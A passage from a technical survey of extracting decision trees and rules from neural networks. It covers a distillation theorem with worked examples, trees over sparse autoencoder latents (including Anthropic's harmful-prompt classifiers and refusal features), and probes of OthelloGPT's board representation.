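A PAC-learning algorithm receives only a sample of inputs and the correct answer for each, while a PAC-distillation algorithm also receives the network, including its weights. Having the network can't make the problem harder, because the algorithm could always use it to label the sample and ignore the weights.

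Choosing which inputs to run can save a lot of work, as with the model that has a million yes-or-no variables but whose answer depends on only three of them. Researchers conjecture that learning such a function from noisy examples takes on the order of dᵏ steps, where d is the number of variables and k the number that matter, which is 10¹⁸ steps here. Someone who can query the model can instead start with two inputs that get different answers and change one to match the other on half of the variables where they differ. The new input's answer must differ from that of at least one of the original two, so the search repeats with the new input and that one. About 20 halvings find a variable that matters.

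### The linear representation property

Trees are harder to find this way, so Boix-Adserà also uses the network's activations. Suppose a small network classifies reviews from four yes-or-no inputs, which record whether a review contains "broke", "replacement", "returned" and "kettle". Its answers match this tree exactly:

- If "broke" is present, answer "yes" if "replacement" is also present and "no" otherwise.
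- If "broke" is absent, answer "no" if "returned" is present and "yes" otherwise.

Write b, p and t for the first three inputs, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. The network ignores "kettle" and has four ReLU units:

u₁ = max(0, b + p − 1)

u₂ = max(0, b − p)

u₃ = max(0, t − b)

u₄ = max(0, 1 − b − t)

The network outputs "yes" when u₁ + u₄ is above 0.5. Exactly one unit is on for each review, and each unit corresponds to one leaf of the tree.

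The sum u₁ + u₂ is 1 when "broke" is present and 0 when it is absent, so a weighted sum of the activations gives the answer to the tree's top question. No weighted sum does the same for "replacement", because the activations don't depend on that word when "broke" is absent.

In general, let φ(x) be the list of all m activations on input x. A function g has the *linear representation property* if there are weights w such that

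w · φ(x) = g(x) for every input x, with ‖w‖ ≤ τ.

Here ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The limit τ matters because very large weights could amplify faint traces of almost anything in the activations. In this example each unit matches one of the tree's paths, but it is enough for some weighted sum of the units to match each path.

### The theorem

The theorem has four conditions:

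- The input consists of d yes-or-no variables, and the network's answers match those of a tree with s nodes and depth r.
- For every path that starts at the root, including those that stop before a leaf, the AND of its conditions has the linear representation property. This has to hold exactly, on every possible input.
- The weights for each AND have length at most τ, and the list of activations has length at most B.
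- The algorithm can run the network, read its activations and draw independent inputs from the distribution of interest.

The algorithm then achieves any chosen ε and δ in time polynomial in d, m, s, 2ʳ, 1/ε, log(1/δ), τ and B. The number of inputs it draws from the distribution grows only with the logarithm of d. If the inputs are *uniform*, meaning that every combination of values is equally likely, the 2ʳ disappears.

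It disappears because long paths hardly matter for uniform inputs. Only about one such input in a million satisfies a given set of 20 conditions, so the algorithm can stop at a depth of about log(s/ε) and lose very little fidelity. But in real text, if a tree tests for one rare word after another, most reviews follow the long path where each word is absent. The factor 2ʳ is harmless for a balanced tree, whose depth is about log₂ s, but a tree with 30 leaves in a single chain has a depth of 29, and 2²⁹ is about 537 million.

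The table compares this with the best earlier results that Boix-Adserà cites. An exponent of O(log s) is at most a constant times log s.

| What the algorithm can use | Inputs | Running time | Size of the tree it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labelled examples | any distribution | d^O(log s) | may reach d^Ω(log s) |
| Queries | uniform | about d² × s^O(log log s), for a fixed ε | s |
| Activations, with the property above | uniform | polynomial in d, s and the other parameters | s |
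| Activations, with the property above | any distribution | polynomial in those and 2ʳ | s |

For 1,000 inputs and a tree of size 64, d^(log s) is 10¹⁸ and d² × s^(log log s) is about 47 billion, if the constants are 1 and the logarithms are base 2. The theorem doesn't specify the exponents in its polynomial, so the last two rows have no comparable figure.

The query result comes from *Properly learning decision trees in almost polynomial time* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2021). Its algorithm measures each variable's *influence*, the chance that redrawing the variable's value at random changes the answer. A greedy algorithm puts the most influential variable at the top of the tree. This one tries every variable on a short list of the most influential, which helps when several tie, as "broke", "replacement" and "returned" do in the review network. Polynomial time is possible with queries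 if the result doesn't have to be a tree, but the known methods return a weighted sum of parity functions, which is hardly readable.

In *Open Problem* (2022), Blanc and colleagues challenged researchers to find a fully polynomial query algorithm for trees. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) still relies on their 2021 bound. The hardness result of Koch, Strassle and Tan makes a polynomial query algorithm very unlikely for arbitrary input distributions. Boix-Adserà avoids that obstacle by assuming more about the network.

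### Extracting the tree for the review network

The algorithm first searches for conjunctions that the network represents, then builds a tree out of them. For the review network, with a depth limit of two and uniform inputs, it works as follows:

1. It starts with the empty path, whose AND is always 1. The sum of all four units is also always 1, so the empty path passes.
2. It lists the eight single conditions (each word present or absent) and fits a *linear probe* for each, which is the weighted sum of activations that best predicts the condition with weights no longer than τ. For "broke", present or absent, the mean squared error is zero. It is 0.125 for "replacement" and "returned" and 0.25 for "kettle". At this stage the algorithm accepts errors up to 0.0625 and rejects errors of 0.125 or more, so only the two conditions on "broke" pass.
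3. It extends each of these with every condition on the other three words, which gives 12 pairs, such as "broke and not replacement". The search stops here because of the depth limit.
4. For each conjunction it has listed, it estimates the share of all inputs that satisfy the conjunction and get a "yes", minus the share that satisfy it and get a "no". The result is +0.25 for "broke and replacement", −0.25 for "broke and not replacement", and 0 for "broke and returned", where the answers are evenly mixed.
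5. It works upwards from the longest conjunctions and keeps the best subtree below each one. A tree's score is the total size of its leaves' estimates, ignoring signs, which equals 2 × fidelity − 1. Below "broke", a split on "replacement" scores 0.5 and the other two words score 0. Below "not broke", "returned" scores 0.5. The full tree scores 1, so its fidelity is 100 per cent.

CART would miss this tree because the correct top split, on "broke", doesn't help by itself. The tree on outputs failed on XOR for the same reason. CART would start with "replacement" or "returned" instead, and with two questions per path it would reach only 75 per cent fidelity.

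The savings grow with the number of inputs. With 100 words instead of four, there are 20,001 conjunctions of up to two conditions, but the algorithm lists just 597 of them if only the two conditions on "broke" pass. A condition that passes by accident adds some work but doesn't damage the tree, because the last step can leave it out.

Boix-Adserà also proves that few conjunctions can pass. Different conjunctions are different enough as functions that weighted sums with limited weights can't approximate very many of them at once. The number of conjunctions of k conditions that can pass is at most

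2^(3k+4) × τ² × B².

For the review network, τ = 2 and B = 1, so at most 512 single conditions and 4,096 pairs could pass. These limits are useless with four words, because there are far fewer conditions and pairs than that to begin with. But the limits would stay the same if the network received 100,000 words and its output still depended only on those four. There would then be 200,000 single conditions and about 20 billion pairs.

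### Tests on random trees

Boix-Adserà tested the method on 20 random trees over 100 yes-or-no inputs, five at each depth from two to five. For each tree, he trained a five-layer ResNet (a network with connections that skip layers) on 100,000 random examples, or a million for the deepest trees. He kept a set number of conjunctions with the lowest probe error at each depth, rather than using a fixed error threshold. The table shows how often the extracted trees gave the right answer.

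| Depth | Conjunctions kept | Accuracy on the five trees (%) | Average number of probes | Share of all possible conjunctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 2,141 | 10.7% |
| 3 | 10 | 100, 100, 100, 87, 100 | 4,090 | 0.31% |
| 3 | 50 | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 18,341 | 1.4% |
| 4 | 10 | 87, 81, 88, 74, 75 | 6,023 | 0.009% |
| 4 | 200 | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 93,519 | 0.15% |
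| 5 | 10 | 81, 73, 69, 72, 75 | 7,930 | 0.0003% |
| 5 | 200 | 100, 100, 94, 100, 96 | 131,617 | 0.005% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 100, 100, 97, 100, 100 | 539,362 | 0.02% |

With enough probes, the method recovered 19 of the 20 trees, to the nearest per cent. At depth five, it did so after testing about one in 4,600 of the 2.5 billion possible conjunctions. The networks' activations must therefore contain much information about the paths of the trees they learned.

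These tests are still easy, because each network learned a function that was a small tree, on uniform inputs. Boix-Adserà leaves less artificial tests to future work. He compares the number of probes with an exhaustive search, but doesn't compare the trees with the ones CART or TREPAN would extract from the same networks. Because he ranked the probes instead of applying the theorem's threshold, the results support the linear representation property but don't test its exact form.

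### What the theorem leaves out

The extracted tree still splits on the raw inputs. The activations help the algorithm choose which words to split on, but words make poor splits because they have low coverage and depend on context. Even if the network has a direction in its activations for "the reviewer is complaining about a return", the tree can't split on it.

The theorem also assumes that a small tree exists. It does not cover a network that adds up evidence from many features, or one that a small tree matches on only 90 per cent of inputs, which is the most one could hope for with a language model. For such cases, Boix-Adserà defines *agnostic* distillation, where the aim is to do nearly as well as the best available tree. He shows that this takes a very large number of samples for some classes of model, but he has no efficient algorithm for trees. Blanc and colleagues' slower method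 covers imperfect matches if the inputs are uniformly distributed.

The algorithm fits its probes on uniformly random inputs even when the distribution of interest is different, which is a problem for text. For the airline tweets, a random input would contain about 2,600 different words, compared with about nine in a real tweet. There is no reason to expect a network trained on tweets to satisfy the linear representation property on such inputs. Boix-Adserà says the guarantee could be extended to an approximate version of the property, which would at least allow small errors.

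How often trained networks have the property is an open question. Boix-Adserà cites many studies in which a weighted sum of activations recovered meaningful information, such as the sentiment of a text, the truth of a statement or the positions of the pieces in a game of Othello. There are also proofs for some simple cases. After a network learns one function of a few inputs by gradient-based training, a weighted sum of its activations with small weights can compute any other function of the same inputs. But the theorem requires the property for every path of an unknown tree, which is much stronger than having it for a few concepts that researchers chose to test. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, lists "How true is the linear representation hypothesis?" among its unanswered questions.

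### Richer targets than trees

Le and Weber (2026), in *Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization*, extended the theorem to computations that repeat a simple step. Their example is deciding whether a path of at most two links connects the first point to the last in a graph of n points. An ordinary tree has to rule out every possible midpoint, which takes at least 2ⁿ⁻² leaves, or 262,144 for 20 points. A procedure that updates each point from its neighbours can decide this in two rounds, and a small tree can describe the update.

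Le and Weber therefore extract a small tree inside a loop. They assume that, for each conjunction in the tree, the original network linearly represents the result of running the loop with that conjunction as the update rule. The running time is still exponential in the number of points, so they claim efficiency only when that number is fixed.

Their experiments used six points and were less successful than Boix-Adserà's. For update trees of depth two, the original networks were 100 per cent accurate and the extracted procedures were 74 to 76 per cent accurate. At depth three, the extracted procedures reached 90 to 91 per cent, but at depths four and five they were below 70 per cent, and the original networks were also less accurate. The probes only weakly support the assumption. With a strict limit on the weights, their average error on new inputs ranged from 0.22 to 1.9. If these are mean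 squared errors, most are worse than that of the best constant guess, which is at most 0.25 for a yes-or-no function.

Other researchers use logic circuits, which can reuse an intermediate result that a tree must repeat on several branches. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) trains circuits of two-input gates to imitate a network. *How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate* (2026) works with two small language models, DistilGPT2 and BERT-base, and a standard collection of tweets. One possible reason for choosing logic is the speculative hypothesis in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) that "soft" Boolean formulas are central to many of the more complex computations in neural networks.

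Boix-Adserà considers decision trees and very small circuits "almost certainly insufficient" for a whole language model, mainly because language models memorise far more information than such small objects can hold. He suggests separating the memory from the reasoning, for example by pairing a large store of facts with a small RASP program or a circuit in which only a few concepts are active at a time. He also suggests keeping the lower layers and replacing only the higher ones, which may do more of the reasoning.

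## Decision trees over sparse autoencoder latents

Boix-Adserà's trees still split on words, but a tree could split on a model's activations instead. If a language model has a direction in its activations for complaints about returns, the strength of that direction could be a column in the table, with wider coverage than a single word. The column would resemble one of Ramon and colleagues' metafeatures, but the grouping would come from the model under study and could depend on context.

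A decision tree can easily split on the individual units of a layer, since each one already produces a number for every token, but these splits are poor because a single unit rarely stands for one thing.

### Superposition

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a unit in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Units like this are *polysemantic*, and a decision tree that split on one would send unrelated texts down the same branch. A possible cause is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own combination of units.

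Suppose a layer has only two units but must represent three properties of a review: whether it mentions a return, whether it mentions the price and whether it is sarcastic. The two activations give a point in a plane, and each property can have its own direction in that plane, 120 degrees from the other two.

| Property | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Return | 1 | 0 |
| Price | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Sarcasm | −0.5 | −0.87 |

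A property's measurement is the sum of the two activations, each multiplied by the corresponding number in the property's row, with a negative total replaced by zero. If a review mentions only a return, the activations are (1, 0) and the three measurements are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If it mentions a return and the price, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and both properties measure 0.5 instead of 1. If all three properties are present, the activations cancel out and every measurement is zero. Superposition therefore works only if few features are present at once. This is plausible for text, because each token relates to very few of the subjects a model can represent.

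### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover these directions from the activations alone. Its input x is the list of activations at one layer for one token. The *encoder* computes a number for each latent, and there are usually many more latents than activations:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

A latent *fires* when this number is above zero. The *decoder* then rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum of directions, one for each latent:

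x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Training adjusts the weights eᵢ, the directions dᵢ and the constants to minimise the average of this loss over many tokens:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + f₃‖d₃‖ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises active latents, so that only a few fire on each token. Without the lengths ‖dᵢ‖, training could lower the penalty just by shrinking the latents and lengthening the directions. A larger λ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest latents, or give each latent its own learned threshold.

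The penalty also causes *shrinkage*, which means that latents are smaller than the features they represent. Suppose one feature is present with a strength of 1, and its latent has value f and a direction of length 1. The loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the latent is 0.9, and a tenth of the feature stays in the *residual*, x − x̂.

Anthropic has applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a large commercial model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the model's activations. On average, fewer than 300 latents fired on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. One latent fires on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, and many respond to the same concept in several languages. But about 65 per cent of the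 latents in the largest dictionary were *dead*, meaning they never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens.

### Growing the tree

The procedure is the same as for the bank's table, with different columns:

1. Choose the layer whose activations the autoencoder reads. Templeton and colleagues chose the middle of the model because they expected to find abstract features there. They used the *residual stream*, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to.
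2. Run the model on each review and combine the latents into one row. A review of 100 tokens has 100 sets of latents, so this step needs some form of *pooling*. One option keeps only the latents at the last token, by which point the model has read the whole review. Another takes each latent's maximum over all the tokens.
3. Set a threshold close to zero, so that each column records whether the latent fired.
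4. Label each row with the model's answer and fit a shallow tree. With a million columns, it helps to keep only the latents that differ most between "yes" and "no" reviews.
5. Read the texts on which each latent in the tree fires most strongly, and give it a short label. Researchers often have a language model write the label.

The tree below uses three invented latents for the question of whether the reviewer liked the product. As in the earlier example, 4,000 of 10,000 reviews complain about faults or returns, and the model outputs "yes" for half of all the reviews.

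```
Latent 1: complaint about a fault or return
|
|-- fires (4,000 reviews)
|     Latent 2: a problem has been put right
|       |-- fires:         "yes"  (model agrees on 800 of 900)
|       |-- does not fire: "no"   (model agrees on 2,900 of 3,100)
|
|-- does not fire (6,000 reviews)
      Latent 3: disappointment
        |-- fires:         "no"   (model agrees on 1,700 of 2,000)
        |-- does not fire: "yes"  (model agrees on 3,700 of 4,000)
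```

The tree agrees with the model on 9,100 of the 10,000 reviews, so its fidelity is 91 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for the top split alone. It has four short rules, such as "if the reviewer complains about a fault but the problem has been put right, then yes".

A good set of latents would also handle word order. Latent 2 could fire on "The first one broke but the replacement works" and not on the same review with "broke" and "works" swapped, because a transformer's activations at each token depend on the tokens before it. But the latent itself has to capture the order. If the dictionary only had latents for "something broke" and "something works", both would fire on both reviews, and taking the maximum over tokens would discard which came first.

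### Anthropic's preliminary trees

In October 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic grew trees of this kind to separate harmful from harmless prompts about biological weapons. They reported the work in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, which they asked readers to treat like early results presented at a lab meeting. Their classifiers took either latents or raw activations from the middle layer as input. They trained the classifiers on synthetic prompts and tested them on several other synthetic sets and on one called "human".

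The trees' maximum depth of five questions was chosen on a validation set. Trees over latents did better than trees over raw activations, but both did worse than logistic regression. Logistic regression can form any weighted sum of the raw units, so it can find a useful direction without the autoencoder. A tree tests only one unit or latent at a time, so it gains much more than logistic regression does when the autoencoder has already aligned the latents with meaningful directions.

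Bricken and colleagues still consider a tree a good option when interpretability matters more than performance. They show a simplified tree of depth two with three latents. One fires on mentions of contagious or dangerous pathogens, and the other two fire on specific technical steps in weaponizing a pathogen. All the thresholds are close to zero, so each split depends only on whether the latent fired.

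A logistic regression is harder to follow for a single prompt than a decision tree because many small weights may contribute to the score. *ConceptTree* (2026) compares trees with a sparse linear model for robots that handle objects, using named concepts as inputs. On three tasks, the trees used fewer concepts, and an average path had about three or four conditions. Even so, recent classifiers over latents are mostly linear. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, uses logistic regression with a penalty that sets most weights to zero.

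The choice of pooling method made a large difference in Anthropic's experiments. With the maximum over all tokens, logistic regression on latents matched or beat raw activations on the synthetic sets. On the human set, the last token worked better. Bricken and colleagues don't know why, but taking the maximum gives a classifier about 100 times as many active latents per prompt, so the classifier may have overfitted to quirks of the synthetic prompts. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) also tries summing each latent's activations over the tokens, and calls the best pooling method an open question.

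Adding extra biology text to the autoencoder's training data improved the results on every set except the human one. The texts for the autoencoder and the classifier also had to match the format of the language model's training data, including any tags that mark who is speaking.

Latents also exposed a flaw in the data. One latent with a large weight towards "harmless" fired on requests for academic formatting, such as a word count and italic headers. It was active in 10 to 15 per cent of the prompts in three synthetic sets, and most of those prompts were harmless. Formatting has nothing to do with whether a prompt is dangerous, but it helped predict the label in this data. When Bricken and colleagues removed the latent and retrained the classifier, performance fell on all but two of the synthetic sets and barely changed on the human one.

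Where the latents did worse than raw activations, adding the residual to them closed the gap, which suggests that the latents had missed something relevant. Surprisingly, a classifier that used only the residual did about as well as one that used the latents. Bricken and colleagues suggest shrinkage as the cause, since it leaves a faint copy of every feature in the residual, but they didn't test this.

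### Predicting labels or the model's answers

These trees predict whether a data set labels a prompt as harmful, not whether Claude would refuse it. Like ACT's trees, they therefore aren't extracted rules in the strict sense, even though their input features come from inside the model. The formatting latent, for example, shows that formatting and harmlessness went together in the training data, but not whether formatting affects what Claude does.

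The same is true of *Decision Trees with Features*, a worked example from the interpretability company Goodfire. It uses latents from Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct to predict whether a data set labels a piece of financial news as good or bad for investors. The code tries every combination of one, two or three latents from a list of 85.

| Latents in the tree | Combinations tried | F-score | Balanced accuracy |
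|---|---|---|---|
| Ending relationships, employment or accounts | 85 | 0.69 | 58% |
| New business deals; evaluative language | 3,570 | 0.72 | 70% |
| Currency symbols; ending relationships, employment or accounts; suppressed negative emotions | 98,770 | 0.73 | 69% |

(Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on good news and the accuracy on bad news.)

If half of the items are good news, always answering "good" gives an f-score of 0.67, and the first tree is hardly better than that. The scores are also biased upward, because the code picks the combination that does best on the test items. "Suppressed negative emotions" has little obvious connection to company news, and with almost 100,000 combinations and only about 150 test items, it may well have been selected by chance.

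Refitting Goodfire's trees to the model's own answers would be easy, because the prompts already ask Llama whether the news is good or bad. But nobody appears to have published a tree or rule list over SAE latents that predicts a language model's outputs, even though these latents were widely used in 2025 and 2026.

Several papers come close to fitting decision trees over SAE latents. *ReShap* (2026) fits trees to the moves of game-playing agents, which is the right target, but its trees for Atari games split on 16 numbers from the agent's image network, labelled only F₁ to F₁₆. It also reports fidelity for the full trees but prints versions pruned to depth three, so the reported scores don't apply to the printed trees. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) predicts a game agent's action scores from SAE latents, but with a weighted sum instead of a tree. *Mechanistic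 Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes NeSyFOLD, which records whether each filter in an image network is on or off, learns if-then rules with exceptions from those records, and names the filters by the objects they respond to.

For language models, the closest work predicts the model's mistakes. *HalluSAE* (2026) fits a sparse logistic regression over latents to flag made-up answers. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) adapted this method to multiple-choice questions and reached an average AUC of 0.775, but randomly chosen latents reached 0.761. (AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) A surrogate can therefore appear to have found meaningful latents when random ones would have done nearly as well.

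A strict test would collect the model's answers on new reviews and compare the tree's fidelity with that of a single leaf, a tree over words and a tree over random latents. It should also measure fidelity separately on the reviews that the model gets wrong.

*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) sets four criteria for simple rules that imitate models of tabular data, and they would suit a tree over latents too. The rule has to track the model's graded outputs, come within three percentage points of its accuracy, and agree with its final answers with a *Cohen's kappa* of at least 0.8. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

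κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The invented review tree has an observed agreement of 0.91 and a chance agreement of 0.5, so its kappa is 0.82, which just passes. A tree with a single leaf always gives the same answer, so its kappa is zero even if it agrees with the model 98 per cent of the time because the other answer is rare.

The fourth criterion is that the rule still matches the model after an intervention that keeps only the components the rule names. A simpler experiment would subtract latent 2's contribution, f₂d₂, from the activations in the 900 reviews on the first path. The tree predicts that the model's answers will then change to "no". If they don't change, the latent probably only occurs alongside whatever the model uses. Agreement between the tree's answers and the model's can't show whether the model uses the latent. *Surrogate Fidelity*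 (2026), which tests whether one language model can stand in for another, found that two models can agree on predictions without agreeing on which parts of the input matter.

### Sparse probing on 113 data sets

Anthropic's results come from one subject and a few related data sets. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues ran a much broader test in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), with 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page. They used layer 20 activations from Google's language model Gemma-2-9B, taken at the last token.

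For each task, Kantamneni and colleagues picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them, a method called *sparse probing*. The baselines were five standard methods applied to the raw activations, including logistic regression, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. To test whether adding the latents would help someone who already had these five methods, they chose the method that did best on validation data for each task and measured it on test data. They did this once with sparse probing among the options and once without it.

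With plenty of training data, latents were chosen on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding them slightly lowered average performance. Kantamneni and colleagues expected latents to help more in difficult conditions, so they tried very small training sets, rare classes and randomly flipped labels. On average, latents made no meaningful difference with small training sets or rare classes, and with flipped labels they did worse than plain logistic regression. They were also often worse across eight tasks whose test texts differed from the training texts, for example in language.

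This last result seems to conflict with Anthropic's. In the Anthropic note, latents did better than raw activations on prompts translated into other languages and encodings, with an AUC of 0.96 compared with 0.90. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations, and it didn't fire on the French phrase at all. The autoencoders differ in size, training data and model, so some may have more multilingual latents than others. Anyone who uses a latent as a split needs to test it in each language where the tree will apply.

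They also offer an explanation for Anthropic's success with pooling. With only the last token, latents beat the other methods on 2.2 per cent of tasks, and taking the maximum over tokens raised this to 19.6 per cent on a sample of 60 tasks. But taking the maximum suits latents better than raw activations, whose individual units mean little on their own. When the other methods could use a learned weighted average over tokens instead, the share of tasks on which latents won fell to 8.7 per cent.

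These results don't directly test extracted trees, because sparse probing predicts data set labels with a linear classifier. Someone who wants a readable surrogate may also accept lower accuracy. But the results make it less likely that latents are simply better input features than raw activations, and they are a reason to measure how much accuracy a readable tree loses. If a logistic regression on raw activations predicts the model's answers 97 per cent of the time and a tree over latents does so 91 per cent of the time, the tree misses information that was available at that layer.

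Part of the gap probably comes from the autoencoders. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial activations whose true features are known. Even there, the best autoencoder detected the features with a peak f-score of about 0.88 and did worse than ordinary classifiers trained to find each feature.

### Latents that split, overlap or never stop firing

A dictionary can divide a concept too finely, replacing one broad latent with several narrow ones, which is called *feature splitting*. If 40 latents each cover a different kind of fault in 100 reviews, the top split in the review tree is no longer available. Splitting on one of the 40 would lower the Gini impurity by about 0.001 instead of 0.083, so the tree would have the same coverage problem as a tree that splits on words. An m-of-n split such as "at least one of these 40 latents fires" would fix this if the algorithm can find the right 40.

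In *feature absorption*, a general latent fails to fire on some inputs because a narrower latent already covers them. For example, a latent for complaints may not fire on complaints about delivery. A tree that splits on the complaint latent would then put reviews about late parcels in the branch labelled "no complaint", and a reader would have no reason to suspect the error.

In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) try to prevent splitting and absorption by arranging the latents in a hierarchy. Each narrow latent has a broader parent and can fire only when the parent fires, and training makes parent and child reconstruct the activations together. A Tree SAE is not itself a decision tree, because it has no leaves with answers and a token can activate several branches at once. It could still provide better columns for a decision tree, since a broad latent that fires whenever one of its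 children does is a natural top split. In their tests, it did as well as or better than other designs on both problems.

Cao and colleagues also give a reason to be careful with thresholds close to zero. One of their latents responds mainly to expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning", but also fires weakly on words like "Republican" and "Democrat". A split that only checks whether this latent fired would treat both groups of words alike.

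Some latents fire too often to be useful in a split. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) studies latents that are active on more than 10 per cent of tokens. If a latent fired on 10 per cent of tokens independently, it would fire in practically every review of 100 tokens, and its column would be almost all ones after taking the maximum. On the same assumption, even a latent that fires on 1 per cent of tokens would be active in 63 per cent of these reviews.

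Sun and colleagues argue that dense latents reflect something real in the model, which is a reason not to delete them. When they removed the directions of the dense latents from the activations and trained a new autoencoder on what remained, almost no dense latents appeared. Many of the original dense latents tracked a token's position, its part of speech or how uncertain the model was about the next token. Others seem to change meaning with the text. One pair appeared to separate facts about a casino from a search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Splitting on such a latent might raise a tree's fidelity, but no fixed label would describe the latent.

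The dictionary may also lack a latent for the behavior the tree is meant to predict. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) searched a dictionary of 32,768 latents for signs that a model was about to refuse a question or make up an answer. It found a clear group of latents for refusals but nothing comparable for made-up answers, where the best candidates reflected the topic or phrasing of the question. A tree over this dictionary would have no single good split for made-up answers. A different dictionary might have one, since *FaithfulSAE* (2025) notes that autoencoders trained from different random starting points can learn very different sets of latents. Two people could therefore extract quite different trees from the same model and reviews.

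### Inexact labels and lost information

Even a useful latent can have the wrong label. Kantamneni and colleagues found one that identified Italian places with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatically generated description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another, which responds to strings of numbers, picked out headlines from the Obama administration with an AUC of 0.78, for no obvious reason. A tree that used either latent could have high fidelity but misleading printed rules.

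A fairly direct way to measure this problem is to have a person or a language model answer each label as a question about the text, as in ACT, and then follow the tree using those answers instead of the activations. If the review tree has a fidelity of 91 per cent with the latents but 75 per cent with the labels, the printed rules describe the model much less accurately than the first figure suggests.

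Reconstruction loses information as well. When the latents account for 65 per cent of the variance, up to 35 per cent of it is unavailable to the tree. The missing part may or may not affect the answer, since variance doesn't measure importance. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) describes how to check this by replacing the activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, running the rest of the model as usual, and comparing the outputs. If the model gives the same answer on 98 per cent of reviews, the latents keep nearly everything that matters for this question, and most of the tree's errors come from the tree itself. If it gives the same answer on only 85 per cent, a better tree won't help much.

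### Why the choice of layer matters

The choice of layer affects how much a tree can explain. Sun and colleagues examined dense latents and found that those in early layers mostly tracked structure, such as the position in a sentence, those in middle layers tracked meaning, and those in the last layers tracked the upcoming output. A late layer might therefore have a latent that is active when the model is about to say no. A tree that split only on that latent would have almost perfect fidelity but explain nothing, much like an ACT tree whose first question amounts to "is this spam?".

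In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, the latents that best predicted a refusal stood for features such as hedging, official-sounding deference, polite phrasing, apologies and the word "as", which typically opens the model's refusals. These latents describe how a refusal is worded, so a tree over them would show that the model was about to refuse, but not why. The choice of token at which latents are read has a similar effect. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reads them at the token just before the response, and points out that this captures the model's commitment to a response but leaves out earlier features driven by the input.

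Latents from earlier in the model's computation are more informative. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that latents for harmful concepts trigger the latents that directly produce a refusal. A tree over the harm latents could contain a rule such as "if the prompt asks about weapons and isn't fiction, refuse". But a small tree over earlier latents has to approximate more of the computation that leads to the answer, so fidelity will probably fall as the layer gets earlier. At the very beginning, the activations contain little more than the identity of each token, so the tree would again be splitting on words.

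Reporting trees for several layers would show this trade-off, but none of the trees would explain how the model computes the latents they use. In the review tree, "a problem has been put right" is a single yes-or-no question. The tree doesn't show how the model computed the answer from the words, possibly by matching a complaint in one sentence with a repair in the next. Explaining that computation requires either rules for the individual parts of the model or an account of how the latents in one layer activate those in the next.

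## Trees and rules for single neurons and attention heads

Researchers can also extract rules for one part of a model at a time, using a surrogate that predicts the activation of a single unit or the output of a single attention head instead of the model's answer. One part may depend on only a few things even when the whole model depends on thousands, so a small tree is more likely to fit it. The rule is also easier to test by intervention. If a unit responds to a certain pattern, removing the unit should change the model's output on inputs that contain the pattern and make little difference on others.

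### OthelloGPT's internal board

Much of this work uses OthelloGPT, a transformer with 25 million parameters that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal if a straight line from an empty square crosses one or more of the opponent's discs and then reaches one of the player's own. The crossed discs then change colour.

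According to *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026), OthelloGPT has eight layers and was trained on transcripts of 20 million games. Its only input is the list of moves so far, such as "D3, E3". It was not given the rules or a picture of the board, but over 99 per cent of its predictions are legal moves.

Whether a move is legal depends on who owns the discs around it, so researchers looked for a representation of the board in the model's activations. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) summarises their results. Kenneth Li and colleagues first trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates above 20 per cent, while small neural-network probes had error rates as low as 1.7 per cent. However, the neural-network probes may have computed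 the board themselves. Neel Nanda and colleagues then labelled the discs "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. With these labels, linear probes were more than 99 per cent accurate from the end of layer 4 onwards (of layers 0 to 7).

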